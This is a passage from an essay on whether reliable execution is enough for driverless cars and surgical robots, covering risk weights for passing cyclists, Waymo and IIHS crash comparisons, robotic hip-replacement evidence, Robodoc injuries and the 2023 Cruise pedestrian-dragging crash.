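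The example leaves out the people in oncoming cars and the option of waiting behind the cyclist. Adding them would make the calculation more realistic, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh risks to different people. Some research planners already compute such weights.

### Who chose the weights, and when

A self-driving car selects its path past a cyclist using a rule that people chose, perhaps years earlier. In that sense, those people have not left the moral choice to the machine, even if they never thought about this particular cyclist or noticed that they were ranking anyone.

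Bonnefon and colleagues identify car buyers, manufacturers and governments as three groups that could decide how cars handle ethical dilemmas. The cyclist may not belong to any of these groups. If the decision is political, as Himmelreich argues, the cyclist at least has a say as a citizen, although one vote gives little influence over a number in a company's software.

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts who work on automated vehicles, 12 in universities and 6 in industry, about what a car should take into account. Their answers fell into 13 categories, including safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local custom and the environment. One expert pointed out that a car that accepted no risk might never move.

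The experts then watched a video in which a car is taking a passenger to an important meeting. It comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but the car is not allowed to cross the double yellow lines to use it. Several experts expected the person in the car to take over and pass, which a passenger in a driverless taxi cannot do.

Some experts also volunteered opinions on what the car should do. Only one, a specialist in law, explicitly said it should stay behind the cyclist. Several thought it should cross the lines, because a car that follows a cyclist for a long time can make the cyclist nervous, frustrate other drivers and disrupt traffic. Experts cited safety for both choices, since following avoids a risky manoeuvre and passing ends a situation that could become more dangerous. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts treated safety as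 non-negotiable but obedience to traffic law as conditional.

The study was small, and the questions about the video called for predictions, so it cannot show how most experts think a car should behave. Its conclusion also doesn't settle which of the three paths to choose. An engineer who puts safety first still has to decide whose safety, because the close path is safest for the passenger and the wide path is safest for the cyclist.

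### One patient who has agreed

Most of the possible benefits and harms of surgery fall on the patient, who has usually agreed to the operation. Etzioni and Etzioni note that bioethicists treat autonomy as the leading principle of patient care, so doctors should first heed the patient's preferences. A patient can refuse the robot, ask for another surgeon or accept a greater chance of one harm to avoid another. The cyclist has no such choices, has not agreed to the taxi's weights, probably does not know them, and gains nothing if the passenger arrives on time.

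Many cyclists have no other practical way to get to work, which weakens the argument that they accept the risk by using the road. The exchange of risk is also unequal, because a bicycle hardly endangers the people in a car. However, human drivers do not ask cyclists for permission either, and cyclists would benefit if driverless cars turned out to be safer. Traffic law can partly replace consent by letting the public set limits, but a company still decides within those limits how to treat people who have no contract with it.

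Consent in surgery is imperfect too. An unconscious patient cannot agree to an emergency operation, and a patient who agrees to a robotic one is unlikely to know exactly when the robot will stop. In these cases the surgeon has to judge what is best for one particular patient, while the taxi's engineers choose weights for everyone the taxi may encounter.

### A cut near a nerve

Suppose a robot will remove a tumour close to the nerve that moves one side of the face. A wide cut would take 3 mm of healthy tissue around the tumour, and a narrow cut would take 1 mm. For illustration, suppose the wide cut leaves a 4% chance that the tumour returns and a 10% chance of lasting facial weakness. The narrow cut raises the chance of the tumour returning to 10% but lowers the chance of lasting weakness to 2%.

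If the patient considers the two outcomes equally bad, the narrow cut is better, with a combined score of 12 against 14. If the patient considers the return of the tumour twice as bad as facial weakness, the wide cut is better, with 18 against 22. The arithmetic is similar to that in the cyclist example, but here the patient bears both risks and can say how much each one matters. The surgeon can explain the options, listen to the patient and set the width of the cut before the robot starts. The surgeon and patient can also agree beforehand whether to sacrifice the nerve if the tumour has grown around it.

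Other choices arise during the operation. The tumour may extend further than the scan showed, or the nerve may run through tissue the robot was supposed to remove. A robot that followed the plan perfectly would leave some of the tumour behind or cut the nerve. If it stops instead, the surgeon must choose whether to accept a narrower margin, risk the nerve, or close the wound and ask the patient, who would then need a second operation.

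Smaller changes are harder to refer back to the surgeon, because soft tissue moves and a robot that stopped for every movement would never finish. Suppose the tumour and the nerve are 4 mm apart, and the surgeon has approved a cut 3 mm from the tumour and 1 mm from the nerve. The tissue then compresses until they are only 3 mm apart. The robot can stay 3 mm from the tumour and reach the nerve, stay 1 mm from the nerve and leave only 2 mm around the tumour, or reduce both distances in proportion, to 2.25 mm and 0.75 mm.

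An engineer could describe any of these cuts as following the plan, but each exposes the patient to different risks. Bone hardly changes shape, so a robot that mills bone seldom has this problem. For soft tissue, the surgeon could solve it by specifying which distance takes priority, if the software allows it and someone has asked the patient which risk they would rather take. A robot that has learned from recorded operations may have no such setting, and the patients in those recordings may have had different preferences from the current patient.

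## How much harm reliable machines prevent

People have to choose how much room a taxi gives a cyclist and which margin a surgical robot protects when tissue moves. Defenders of reliable execution can accept this and still argue that these choices matter less than preventing crashes and surgical errors. If driverless taxis injured one person for every five that human drivers injure over the same distance, exactly how much room they gave cyclists might seem a detail. There is now good evidence that one robotaxi company has reduced injuries by that much, but the evidence for surgical robots is much weaker.

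### Waymo's crash record

The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a driver. Waymo's own researchers led the study, which *Traffic Injury Prevention* published in 2025. According to Waymo's summary of the paper, the taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

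Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes, which now make up nearly half of the taxis' injury crashes.

US rules require Waymo to report its crashes, but the human crash rate used for comparison is an estimate. Waymo calculates it by taking police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways, and dividing by the distance people drove. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes. Finally, it adjusts for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, officially estimated at 32% of the total. This adjustment raises the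 human injury-crash rate by almost half, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo confirms these injuries from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so the true number of Waymo crashes with serious injuries may be higher.

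### An independent comparison

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made their own comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US motor insurers fund. The paper has not yet passed peer review, and the mileage comes from Waymo, but the researchers classified the crashes themselves. Robotaxi companies had to report contacts so slight that most drivers would never call the police, so the researchers read each crash description and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, plus doubtful cases. They counted 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

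The table shows their results beside Waymo's. The expected number is how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The intervals in Waymo's column come from a standard Poisson calculation on its crash counts, which treats the human rate as exact.

| Crashes | Waymo: any injury, 271.3 million miles | Teoh and colleagues: serious enough to report to police, about 50 million miles |
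|---|---|---|
| All | 183, with 1,024 expected: 82% fewer (79% to 85% fewer) | 64, with 203 expected: 68% fewer (60% to 75% fewer) |
| With pedestrians | 7, with 93 expected: 93% fewer (84% to 97% fewer) | 1, with 4 expected: 76% fewer (97% fewer to 69% more) |
| With cyclists | 9, with 65 expected: 86% fewer (74% to 94% fewer) | 3, with 2.5 expected: 19% more (62% fewer to 269% more) |

The overall result supports Waymo's claim. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". But the independent figures are too uncertain to show whether pedestrians and cyclists are safer. Even if the taxis had hit no cyclists in 50 million miles, human drivers would have had about an 8% chance of doing the same by luck.

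The two studies also use very different human crash rates. For San Francisco, IIHS gives 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo gives 6.71. IIHS used police reports from the whole urbanised area and did not adjust for unreported crashes or for where the taxis drive. Waymo's rate is probably closer to the risk a person would face on the same trips, so IIHS may understate the taxis' advantage. But at the IIHS rate for cyclist crashes, human drivers would have had about 14 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, rather than the 65 Waymo estimates, and Waymo's nine would be only about a third fewer. That calculation mixes different years and cities, but it shows that the 86% reduction depends heavily on how Waymo estimates human driving.

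Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Empty cars cannot explain the whole gain, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment. The age of the cars doesn't explain it either. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, the taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

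All these comparisons use the average crash rate for human drivers, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues therefore say that a crash rate lower than that of humans does not by itself make a car "safe". A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a stricter standard, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate is difficult to calculate.

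It is also too early to compare deaths. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a reliable result. Quartz (2026) adds that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the figures are weak evidence of how safe they would be on country roads.

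Other companies publish few or no mileage figures, and the United States does not require them to. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that were serious enough to report, but they could not calculate a crash rate without the mileage. Cruise, a Waymo rival, stopped its driverless service in 2023. They judged that the Cruise car was or might have been the main contributor in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% of Waymo's. Waymo's record covers one company's cars in certain cities, so regulators cannot assume that a new company's cars will match it.

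### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

In a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, investigators recorded a "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the last failure in the chain of events before it, and assigned 94% of these to drivers. Advocates of driverless cars often cite this figure as the share of crashes caused by human error, which suggests that replacing the driver could prevent nearly all of them. But NHTSA warned in its 2015 summary of the survey that the critical reason was not necessarily the cause of the crash. If a driver fails to see a pedestrian at an unlit crossing, for example, the critical reason is the driver's mistake, though a street light might have prevented the collision.

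In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020), Alexandra Mueller, Jessica Cicchino and David Zuby of IIHS used the same survey to sort more than 5,000 crashes by the kind of mistake the driver made. In 24%, the driver failed to notice something in time, for example because of distraction or poor visibility. In another 10%, the driver was incapacitated by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep. A car with good sensors and no human weaknesses should avoid both kinds of crash, but together they make up only about a third of the total.

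Most of the remaining crashes involved mistakes such as misjudging what another road user would do, driving too fast for the conditions or choosing the wrong evasive manoeuvre. A driverless car could make these mistakes too, especially if its designers let it drive as fast as people do. The IIHS researchers concluded that preventing these crashes would require designers to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

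Waymo's 82% reduction is consistent with the IIHS estimate of a third, because the estimate covers only crashes that better perception and constant alertness would prevent. Waymo also designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, which many human drivers exceed. Some of its safety advantage therefore comes from decisions about how cautious a car should be, as well as from executing those decisions reliably. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

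### Hip replacements

Surgeons have studied robots in hip replacement more closely than in most operations. The surgeon fits a cup into the pelvis and a stem with a ball on top into the thigh bone. If the hip later dislocates, meaning the ball slips out of the cup, the patient may need another operation. A badly angled cup makes dislocation more likely, so surgeons hoped robots would prevent it by placing the cup more accurately.

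*Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty* (Muñoz-Mahamud, Cortés-Rovira and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 comparisons of robotic and conventional operations. Robots usually placed the cup more accurately. In one randomised trial, 81% of cups in the robotic group were within the target range, compared with 51% in the conventional group.

The largest comparison in the review, by Howell and colleagues (2025), matched 8,033 patients who had robotic surgery with 8,033 similar patients who had conventional surgery. Within 90 days, hospitals readmitted about 7 patients in the robotic group (0.09%) and about 31 in the conventional group (0.39%) for dislocation. If the robot caused the whole difference, using it in about 333 operations would prevent one readmission.

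In earlier trials, by contrast, hips dislocated more often after robotic surgery than after manual surgery. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy* (Kunze, Bovonratwet and colleagues, 2022) combined 12 randomised trials in a network meta-analysis, which can compare treatments that no trial tested directly against each other. Hips dislocated in 12 patients in the robotic groups (4.4%) and 4 in the manual groups (0.7%). But some of the manual patients came from trials with no robotic group, and in the five trials that had one, the manual rate was 3 in 269 (1.1%). These percentages come from adding up patients across trials, not from the network analysis, which found no significant difference in overall complications.

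The most recent specialist assessment is also discouraging. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty* that 93% of their 45 experts agreed that robots do not significantly reduce dislocation. The organisers chose the experts partly because they often operated with robots, so the panel was unlikely to be biased against them.

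### Why the hip studies disagree

The studies tested different kinds of robot. Every robotic trial in the network meta-analysis used Robodoc, an older bone-milling robot, and only for the thigh bone. The surgeon still placed the cup by hand, so the robot could not have improved the cup's angle. Howell and colleagues studied Mako, a newer system in which the surgeon moves a robotic arm that resists leaving the planned boundaries. Mako also guides the placement of the cup. *Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Hip Arthroplasty* (Ogilvie, Kim and colleagues, 2022) criticises several reviews for pooling results from both kinds of machine.

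The encouraging results come from Mako, a robot that a surgeon guides throughout. The preprogrammed robot, which cut on its own, did worse in old trials. Mako's results are therefore not evidence that a robot cutting on its own would be safer than a surgeon.

Patient selection may explain some of the benefit in the larger comparison. Howell and colleagues did not assign patients to the robot at random, and surgeons or hospitals that use robots may differ from those that don't. The robotic group also had fewer surgical-site infections (0.04% against 0.20%), which a better cup angle would not obviously prevent, so the two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. The data came from a database belonging to Stryker, which makes Mako, and omitted the route surgeons took to the joint, which can affect the risk of dislocation.

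Randomisation would avoid the selection problem, but dislocation is so rare that a trial would need more than 4,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 0.39% to 0.09%. The randomised trials in the review by Muñoz-Mahamud and colleagues had between 37 and 73 patients per group. They could show that the robot placed the cup more accurately, but not whether it prevented dislocation.

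The consensus panel's conclusion therefore goes further than its evidence. The trials and reviews it considered do not prove that current robots have no effect on dislocation, and its discussion of dislocation omits the comparison of more than 16,000 patients. The panel also says that a 2024 study favouring robots did not specify dislocation rates, but Muñoz-Mahamud and colleagues report them as 0.4% with a robot and 1.2% without.

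The panel's better argument is that the target itself may be wrong. Surgeons have traditionally aimed for a standard "safe zone" of cup angles, but the best angle may depend on how a patient's spine and pelvis move. Ogilvie and colleagues describe a study of 9,784 patients in which 58% of those whose hips dislocated had a cup inside the safe zone. Even if a robot puts the cup exactly where the surgeon planned, the hip can still dislocate because the plan was wrong for that patient.

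Greater accuracy has not much improved patients' recovery either. In one comparison, patients' legs differed in length by an average of 6.6 mm after robotic surgery and 9.8 mm after conventional surgery, but patients in both groups were about equally likely to notice a difference. Muñoz-Mahamud and colleagues also cite a trial of the Mako robot in knee replacement in which neither patients nor assessors knew which method the surgeon had used. After 12 months, the robot had given patients no meaningful benefit.

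Current surgical robots may prevent a few dislocations after hip replacement, but the evidence does not show a safety gain comparable to Waymo's. The conventional operation already works well for most patients, so a robot has less harm to prevent.

### The argument for early deployment

If a machine causes less harm than people do, delaying its use leads to injuries it would have prevented. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, models the effect of such delays for driverless cars. It compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over 30 years. The cars prevented some deaths during what would have been the waiting period, and they could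 also improve sooner by learning from experience on the road.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, makes a similar point in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, its cars far exceed RAND's lowest threshold. Waymo estimated that it prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days when it was driving over 4 million miles a week. Keeping those cars off the road until they were perfect would be hard to justify to the people injured in the meantime.

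The argument is weaker for a company whose cars are only slightly better than human drivers, because nobody would know that they were better. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles in the IIHS data, a fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive about 85 million miles before the improvement could be clearly distinguished from chance. That is more than all the driverless miles in the IIHS study. Simulation and supervised testing can provide evidence sooner, but a regulator who allowed the cars before then would still risk their being worse than human drivers.

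Deploying driverless cars early can also lead to more crashes overall. Suppose human drivers in a region cause 1,000 serious crashes a year, and driverless cars could take over a fifth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would prevent 20 crashes a year, or 100 over the five years engineers spend developing cars that are 90% safer. The better cars would prevent 180 crashes a year, so if a scandal during those five years delayed them by one year, the loss would exceed the early gain. Teoh and colleagues note that at both Uber and Cruise, a single notorious crash was enough to shut down the driverless programme.

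### Who bears the remaining risk

An average also doesn't show who suffers the remaining injuries. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year. Driverless cars replace all the human drivers and injure 10 occupants and 25 cyclists a year. Total injuries fall by 65%, from 100 to 35, but each cyclist is 25% more likely to be hurt. A cyclist could reasonably object that car occupants received all the benefit.

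In Waymo's own figures, injury crashes fell sharply for pedestrians and cyclists as well as for people in cars, so they do not show this pattern. The IIHS figures for cyclists are consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase in risk. Regulators therefore need separate results for each group of road users, based on enough miles to show whether risk rose or fell. Even then, the crash rate could be lower for cyclists as a whole but higher for those riding at night or on unusual bicycles.

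New surgical methods can also burden some patients more than others. Muñoz-Mahamud and colleagues report that robotic hip operations take longer at first and approach the usual length after about 12 to 17 procedures. Patients treated during that period spend extra time in surgery while the surgeon gains experience that will mainly help later patients. They can make an informed choice only if the surgeon tells them how many times he or she has used the robot.

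## Harm from procedures carried out as programmed

A machine can carry out its programmed procedure and still injure someone. Such injuries test the view that reliable execution is enough, because a more reliable machine might only repeat them. The examples here are a hip-milling robot in Germany, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco, and Waymo taxis that drove past stopped school buses. In each case, we can ask whether more exact execution, a better rule, or ethical reasoning at that moment would have changed the outcome.

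### How Robodoc worked

Robodoc, the predecessor of the TSolution One, was an industrial robot arm that the American company Integrated Surgical Systems adapted to mill thigh bones. Caetano da Rosa (2008) reports in *Operationsroboter* that it was used in about 10,000 hip operations in Germany between 1994 and 2004.

*Robodoc* (Caetano da Rosa, 2007) describes the steps of a robot-assisted hip replacement. Before the operation, the surgeon put pins into the patient's thigh bone as landmarks, and a CT scan recorded the positions of the pins and the bone. At a planning computer, the surgeon chose an implant and decided where it should sit. In the operating theatre, the surgeon opened the hip and removed the head of the thigh bone by hand. The robot then found the pins, matched the bone to the scan and milled a cavity for the implant's stem in about 20 minutes. The surgeon watched on a monitor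 and could interrupt the robot at any time. The surgeon then fitted the stem into the cavity and the cup into the pelvis by hand.

Robodoc was a strictly preprogrammed robot. It milled the planned cavity and could not change the plan during the operation or yield to resistance as a surgeon's hand does.

Surgeons expected implants to last longer if the robot prepared the bone, for two reasons. The stem was not cemented, so bone had to grow onto it, and they thought this would happen faster and better if the cavity fitted closely. They also expected an exactly positioned implant to carry the patient's weight better. They hoped the robot would also prevent the cracks that can occur when a surgeon prepares the bone by hand.

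A trauma hospital in Frankfurt bought the first Robodoc in 1994 and performed 4,931 operations with it over ten years. The hospital told patients on its website that there were no complications specific to the robot. About 60 German hospitals eventually bought a Robodoc, though most used it fewer than 100 times. Early press coverage was enthusiastic, and patients began asking for the robot.

Nobody had shown that these patients would be better off. The manufacturer could not sell Robodoc in the United States because the FDA required more extensive studies in people than the company had done, but German law allowed hospitals to use such a device without clinical trials. According to Caetano da Rosa, the main test was whether the device was safe, and measuring how long the implants lasted would have taken about 15 years.

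### A more accurate operation with worse results

Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, randomly assigned 154 patients to Robodoc or to a conventional operation with the same type of implant, and followed them for two years. Surgeons began 74 operations with the robot but had to finish 13 of them (18%) by hand because the system failed. The table compares the remaining 61 patients with the manual group.

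| Result | Robodoc | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the operation | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average tilt of the stem from the line of the bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Patients whose hip dislocated | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Further surgery for repeated dislocation and a pronounced limp | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

The robot was clearly more accurate, and its patients scored better on some measures of hip function during the first year, but the scores no longer differed after two years. Hips in the robotic group also dislocated almost five times as often. In all the further operations, surgeons found a rupture in the tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the pelvis during walking. Honl and colleagues believed that muscle damage had caused the extra dislocations and concluded that Robodoc needed more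 development before hospitals could justify using it widely.

The muscle damage explains how a more accurate operation could have a worse result. Robodoc's accuracy was in cutting the bone cavity that the plan specified. According to Caetano da Rosa, the robot needed a larger opening than a surgeon working by hand. He also quotes the orthopaedic surgeon Ludwig Zichner, who had reoperated on several Robodoc patients and said that the milling had destroyed a lot of soft tissue.

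Zichner also thought a close fit could do harm, because if the surgeon planned a very tight cavity, the robot milled away all the tissue inside the bone that could have formed new bone around the stem. This is one surgeon's opinion, but it challenges the main reason for buying the robot. Later laboratory tests raised a similar doubt. They found in 2004 that robotic milling did not make the stem any more stable at first, according to the MDS's *Tätigkeitsbericht*, an activity report from the medical advisory body of Germany's public health insurers.

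Honl and colleagues weakened their comparison by leaving the 13 converted patients out of the robotic group, so the two groups were no longer exactly as randomized. But even if none of those 13 had a dislocation, the rate among all 74 patients would be 15%, still about four times the manual rate.

A more serious limitation is that the finding comes from one trial. A second randomised trial found similar complication rates with and without the robot, although the MDS considered that trial much weaker. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* (Ron, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 studies of hip robots, and only Honl's team had found more dislocations and repeat operations with a robot. Honl's trial also seems to account for 11 of the 12 dislocations after robotic surgery in the pooled analysis by Kunze and colleagues.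 The extra dislocations may therefore have been related to how the surgeons in that trial reached the joint, as well as to the robot.

*Evidence for robots* (Shenoy and Nathwani, 2017) describes another series, of 97 Robodoc hips, with a technical complication rate of 9.3%. In some operations the milling stopped and the surgeon had to match the bone to the plan again. In others the thigh bone cracked, or the robot milled into the bony prominence where the gluteus medius attaches. Overall, the results were about as good as with manual surgery. Some of the complications were failures of execution, which a better robot might have avoided.

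### Complaints without a distinctive injury

Erna-Maria Götz, one of the patients who turned against Robodoc, had chosen it in 1997 after seeing a television programme. She came out of the operation with permanent muscle wasting, a limp and an 80% loss of walking ability. In January 2003, she founded a group for people who believed the robot had injured them. The news magazine *Der Spiegel* published a critical article that month, and the public health insurers commissioned an assessment of the method in the autumn.

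MDS assessors found no evidence that Robodoc improved patients' movement or the likely lifespan of their implants compared with milling by hand. Complications tended to be more common with the robot, though the studies varied widely. In 2004, ten years after the method was introduced, the assessors concluded that it was still at the stage of clinical testing. After more critical television coverage and a statement from the German regulator in May, hospitals stopped using the robot.

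In *Konsequenzen des Evidenzberichts und der Einzelfallbewertung der Methode Robodoc® für die Begutachtungspraxis*, Schräder (2005) compared this assessment with 44 individual complaints. The patients had suffered the whole range of injuries that can follow a hip replacement, including nerve damage and dislocation, but none specific to the robot.

That finding does not clear Robodoc, because a robot can make an ordinary injury more common without making it look any different. In the trial by Honl and colleagues, hips dislocated in 18.0% of the robotic group and 3.75% of the manual group. If the robotic method caused the whole difference, it caused about 79% of the dislocations in its group ((18.0 − 3.75) / 18.0 = 0.79). Yet a doctor who examined each of the 11 patients with dislocations in that group could not have told which of them would have been fine after a manual operation. Complaints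 alone also cannot reveal an increase, since they leave out the patients who recovered well.

### The court ruling of 2006

In *Urteil VI ZR 323/04* (2006), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) considered the case of a patient who had a five-and-a-half-hour Robodoc operation in 1995. The surgeon placed the prosthesis exactly, but the operation damaged a nerve, and the patient lost some of the function of her leg and foot. She sued the hospital and two of its doctors.

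The lower courts found no mistake in how the surgeon had operated. An expert told them that a surgeon fitting the cup can overstretch the nerve because there is so little room, and cannot always avoid it. Robodoc milled only the thigh bone, so by this explanation, the injury happened during a manual part of the operation. The length of the operation was not evidence of a mistake either, because it included setting up the robot, rebuilding the roof of the hip socket, exposing the nerve and cutting through almost 15 cm of fat.

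The patient also argued that the doctors had not told her enough. They had said that Robodoc was new and that she could have a conventional operation instead, but the court held that this was insufficient. Doctors need not mention that a standard treatment could have unknown complications, because this would only worry the patient, but when a method is new and its risks are still unclear, they must say explicitly that it may carry unknown risks. The patient can then choose between a conventional operation with known risks and a new one with promised advantages and risks that are not fully understood.

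She still lost, because she had accepted the risk that materialised. Doctors had twice warned her about nerve damage, although they had been describing the conventional operation, so the lack of a warning about other, unknown risks made no legal difference. For the same reason, the court did not have to decide whether the doctors should also have told her that a longer operation might endanger the nerve. It noted that a study linking Robodoc to more nerve injuries appeared only in 2003, and that there was no evidence of critics connecting long operations with nerve damage in 1995.

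Under the ruling, a new method is acceptable only if doctors have responsibly weighed its likely benefits and harms against those of standard treatment. The duties to weigh these and to warn the patient both apply before the robot starts to cut, so even perfect performance by the robot could not have fulfilled them.

### What could have prevented the Robodoc injuries

More exact milling would probably not have helped the patients with torn tendons, because the robot was already more accurate than a surgeon and the damage was outside the bone. A more reliable robot would have left fewer operations for surgeons to finish by hand, but it would also have exposed more patients to the full procedure.

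A better procedure might have prevented much of the harm. The plan could have included the muscles as tissue to protect, and engineers could have designed a smaller tool that needed less room. Better rules for introducing the robot would also have helped. If German hospitals had been allowed to use Robodoc only in controlled trials until they knew how patients fared, they could have discovered a harmful side effect after a few hundred operations instead of thousands.

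It is difficult to see how ethical reasoning could have protected these patients unless the robot also knew that the milling was damaging the muscle and that the damage might later cause a dislocation. A person capable of moral judgement was already watching the monitor and could stop the machine. Surgeons let the milling continue because they did not know it was doing harm. Caetano da Rosa reports that many doctors recognised the risks only gradually.

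Any ethical failure came earlier, in decisions that people had years to make. Hospitals promoted an unproven method, and at least one assured patients that it had no special complications. According to the MDS, if complications followed, surgeons who had presented Robodoc as routine or as superior to manual surgery had failed to inform their patients properly.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

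On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who analysed the crash in a 2024 conference paper, notes that the published version of Exponent's report is redacted. Cruise paid for the investigation, but the findings are detailed and several are unflattering to the company.

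According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the taxi's software at first correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the car that hit her. Just before the taxi struck her, she was largely hidden from its lidar, the laser sensors it used to detect and follow objects. The software then classified the impact as a collision from the side.

Because of that mistake, the taxi followed its programmed response to a side collision, which was to move out of traffic. After a frontal collision with a person, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* gives its speed while moving out of traffic as 7.7 miles per hour. The software had also mistaken the taxi's position. The taxi was already in the lane beside the kerb, so there was little reason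 to move.

The Autopian quotes Exponent's finding that the taxi's left rear wheel was spinning on the woman's leg, at a different speed from the other wheels. The software mistook the difference for a broken wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car. Without that mistake, the taxi would have kept looking for a place to pull over and could have dragged her further. Her legs had been visible to the lidar, so the taxi had some of the information it needed, but its software did not conclude that someone was underneath.

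In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the company's description of the defect in the NHTSA recall document, the car might try to pull over after some collisions "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise said this could happen when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

### Moving away from a possible victim

Defenders of reliable execution can reasonably describe the Cruise crash as a failure of reliability. The designers intended the taxi to stop after hitting a pedestrian, but its software misidentified the collision, so it did not stop. More accurate sensing would have made a difference, unlike more accurate steering or braking. If reliable execution includes recognising the situation correctly, the taxi did not execute its procedure reliably.

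Still, a better rule could have protected the woman even with the same sensors. The software had been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead, she disappeared from its view, and the car registered an impact. A rule could require the taxi to stay stopped after any impact until it had accounted for everyone it had recently detected nearby. Losing track of her would be enough to keep the taxi stopped, even if it could not detect her underneath.

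Such a rule has a cost, because a car that stays in the road after a minor bump may cause another crash. The engineer therefore has to decide how likely it must be that someone is underneath before the car stays put. Let *p* be that probability, *D* the harm of dragging a person and *B* the expected harm of blocking the lane. The car should stay when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Suppose dragging someone is 100 times as bad as the expected result of blocking the lane. The car should then stay still whenever *p*, the probability that someone is underneath, exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. A car that moved unless it was fairly sure someone was underneath would be using far too high a threshold.

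This calculation depends on a moral judgement about how bad the two outcomes are, but engineers can make that judgement in advance. The car then only has to estimate *p* and pass that estimate to the planner. If the collision detector passes on a single label, "side impact", the planner can't account for the possibility that a person might be underneath. If it reports a 95% chance of a side impact and a 5% chance of a trapped pedestrian, the planner can apply the 1% threshold and keep the car where it is.

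A machine that reasoned about ethics would face the same limitation. It might follow the principle that a car must never risk crushing someone to clear a lane, but it would not apply that principle after a collision if it registered nobody underneath. Engineers could make a car check where the woman had gone without giving it ethical principles. A machine ethicist could reply that concern for her would have prompted the check, and a decent human driver would certainly have made it, but the check depends only on remembering that a person was there a moment ago and recognising that people do not vanish.

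Remote supervision might have helped while the taxi was stationary, if the software had waited for a person to look at the camera images before it moved. Once the taxi was moving, a person had almost no time to intervene. At 7.7 miles per hour, a car covers 20 feet in less than two seconds. If it accelerates steadily from a standstill to that speed, it covers the same distance in about three and a half seconds.

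People also showed poor judgement after the crash. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but not that it had then dragged her. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

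### Waymo taxis and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus showing flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing the road. Some states make exceptions for divided roads. Legislators have already made the moral judgement that protecting children is worth a short delay for everyone. Etzioni and Etzioni had such settled questions in mind when they argued that a driverless car usually only needs to obey the law.

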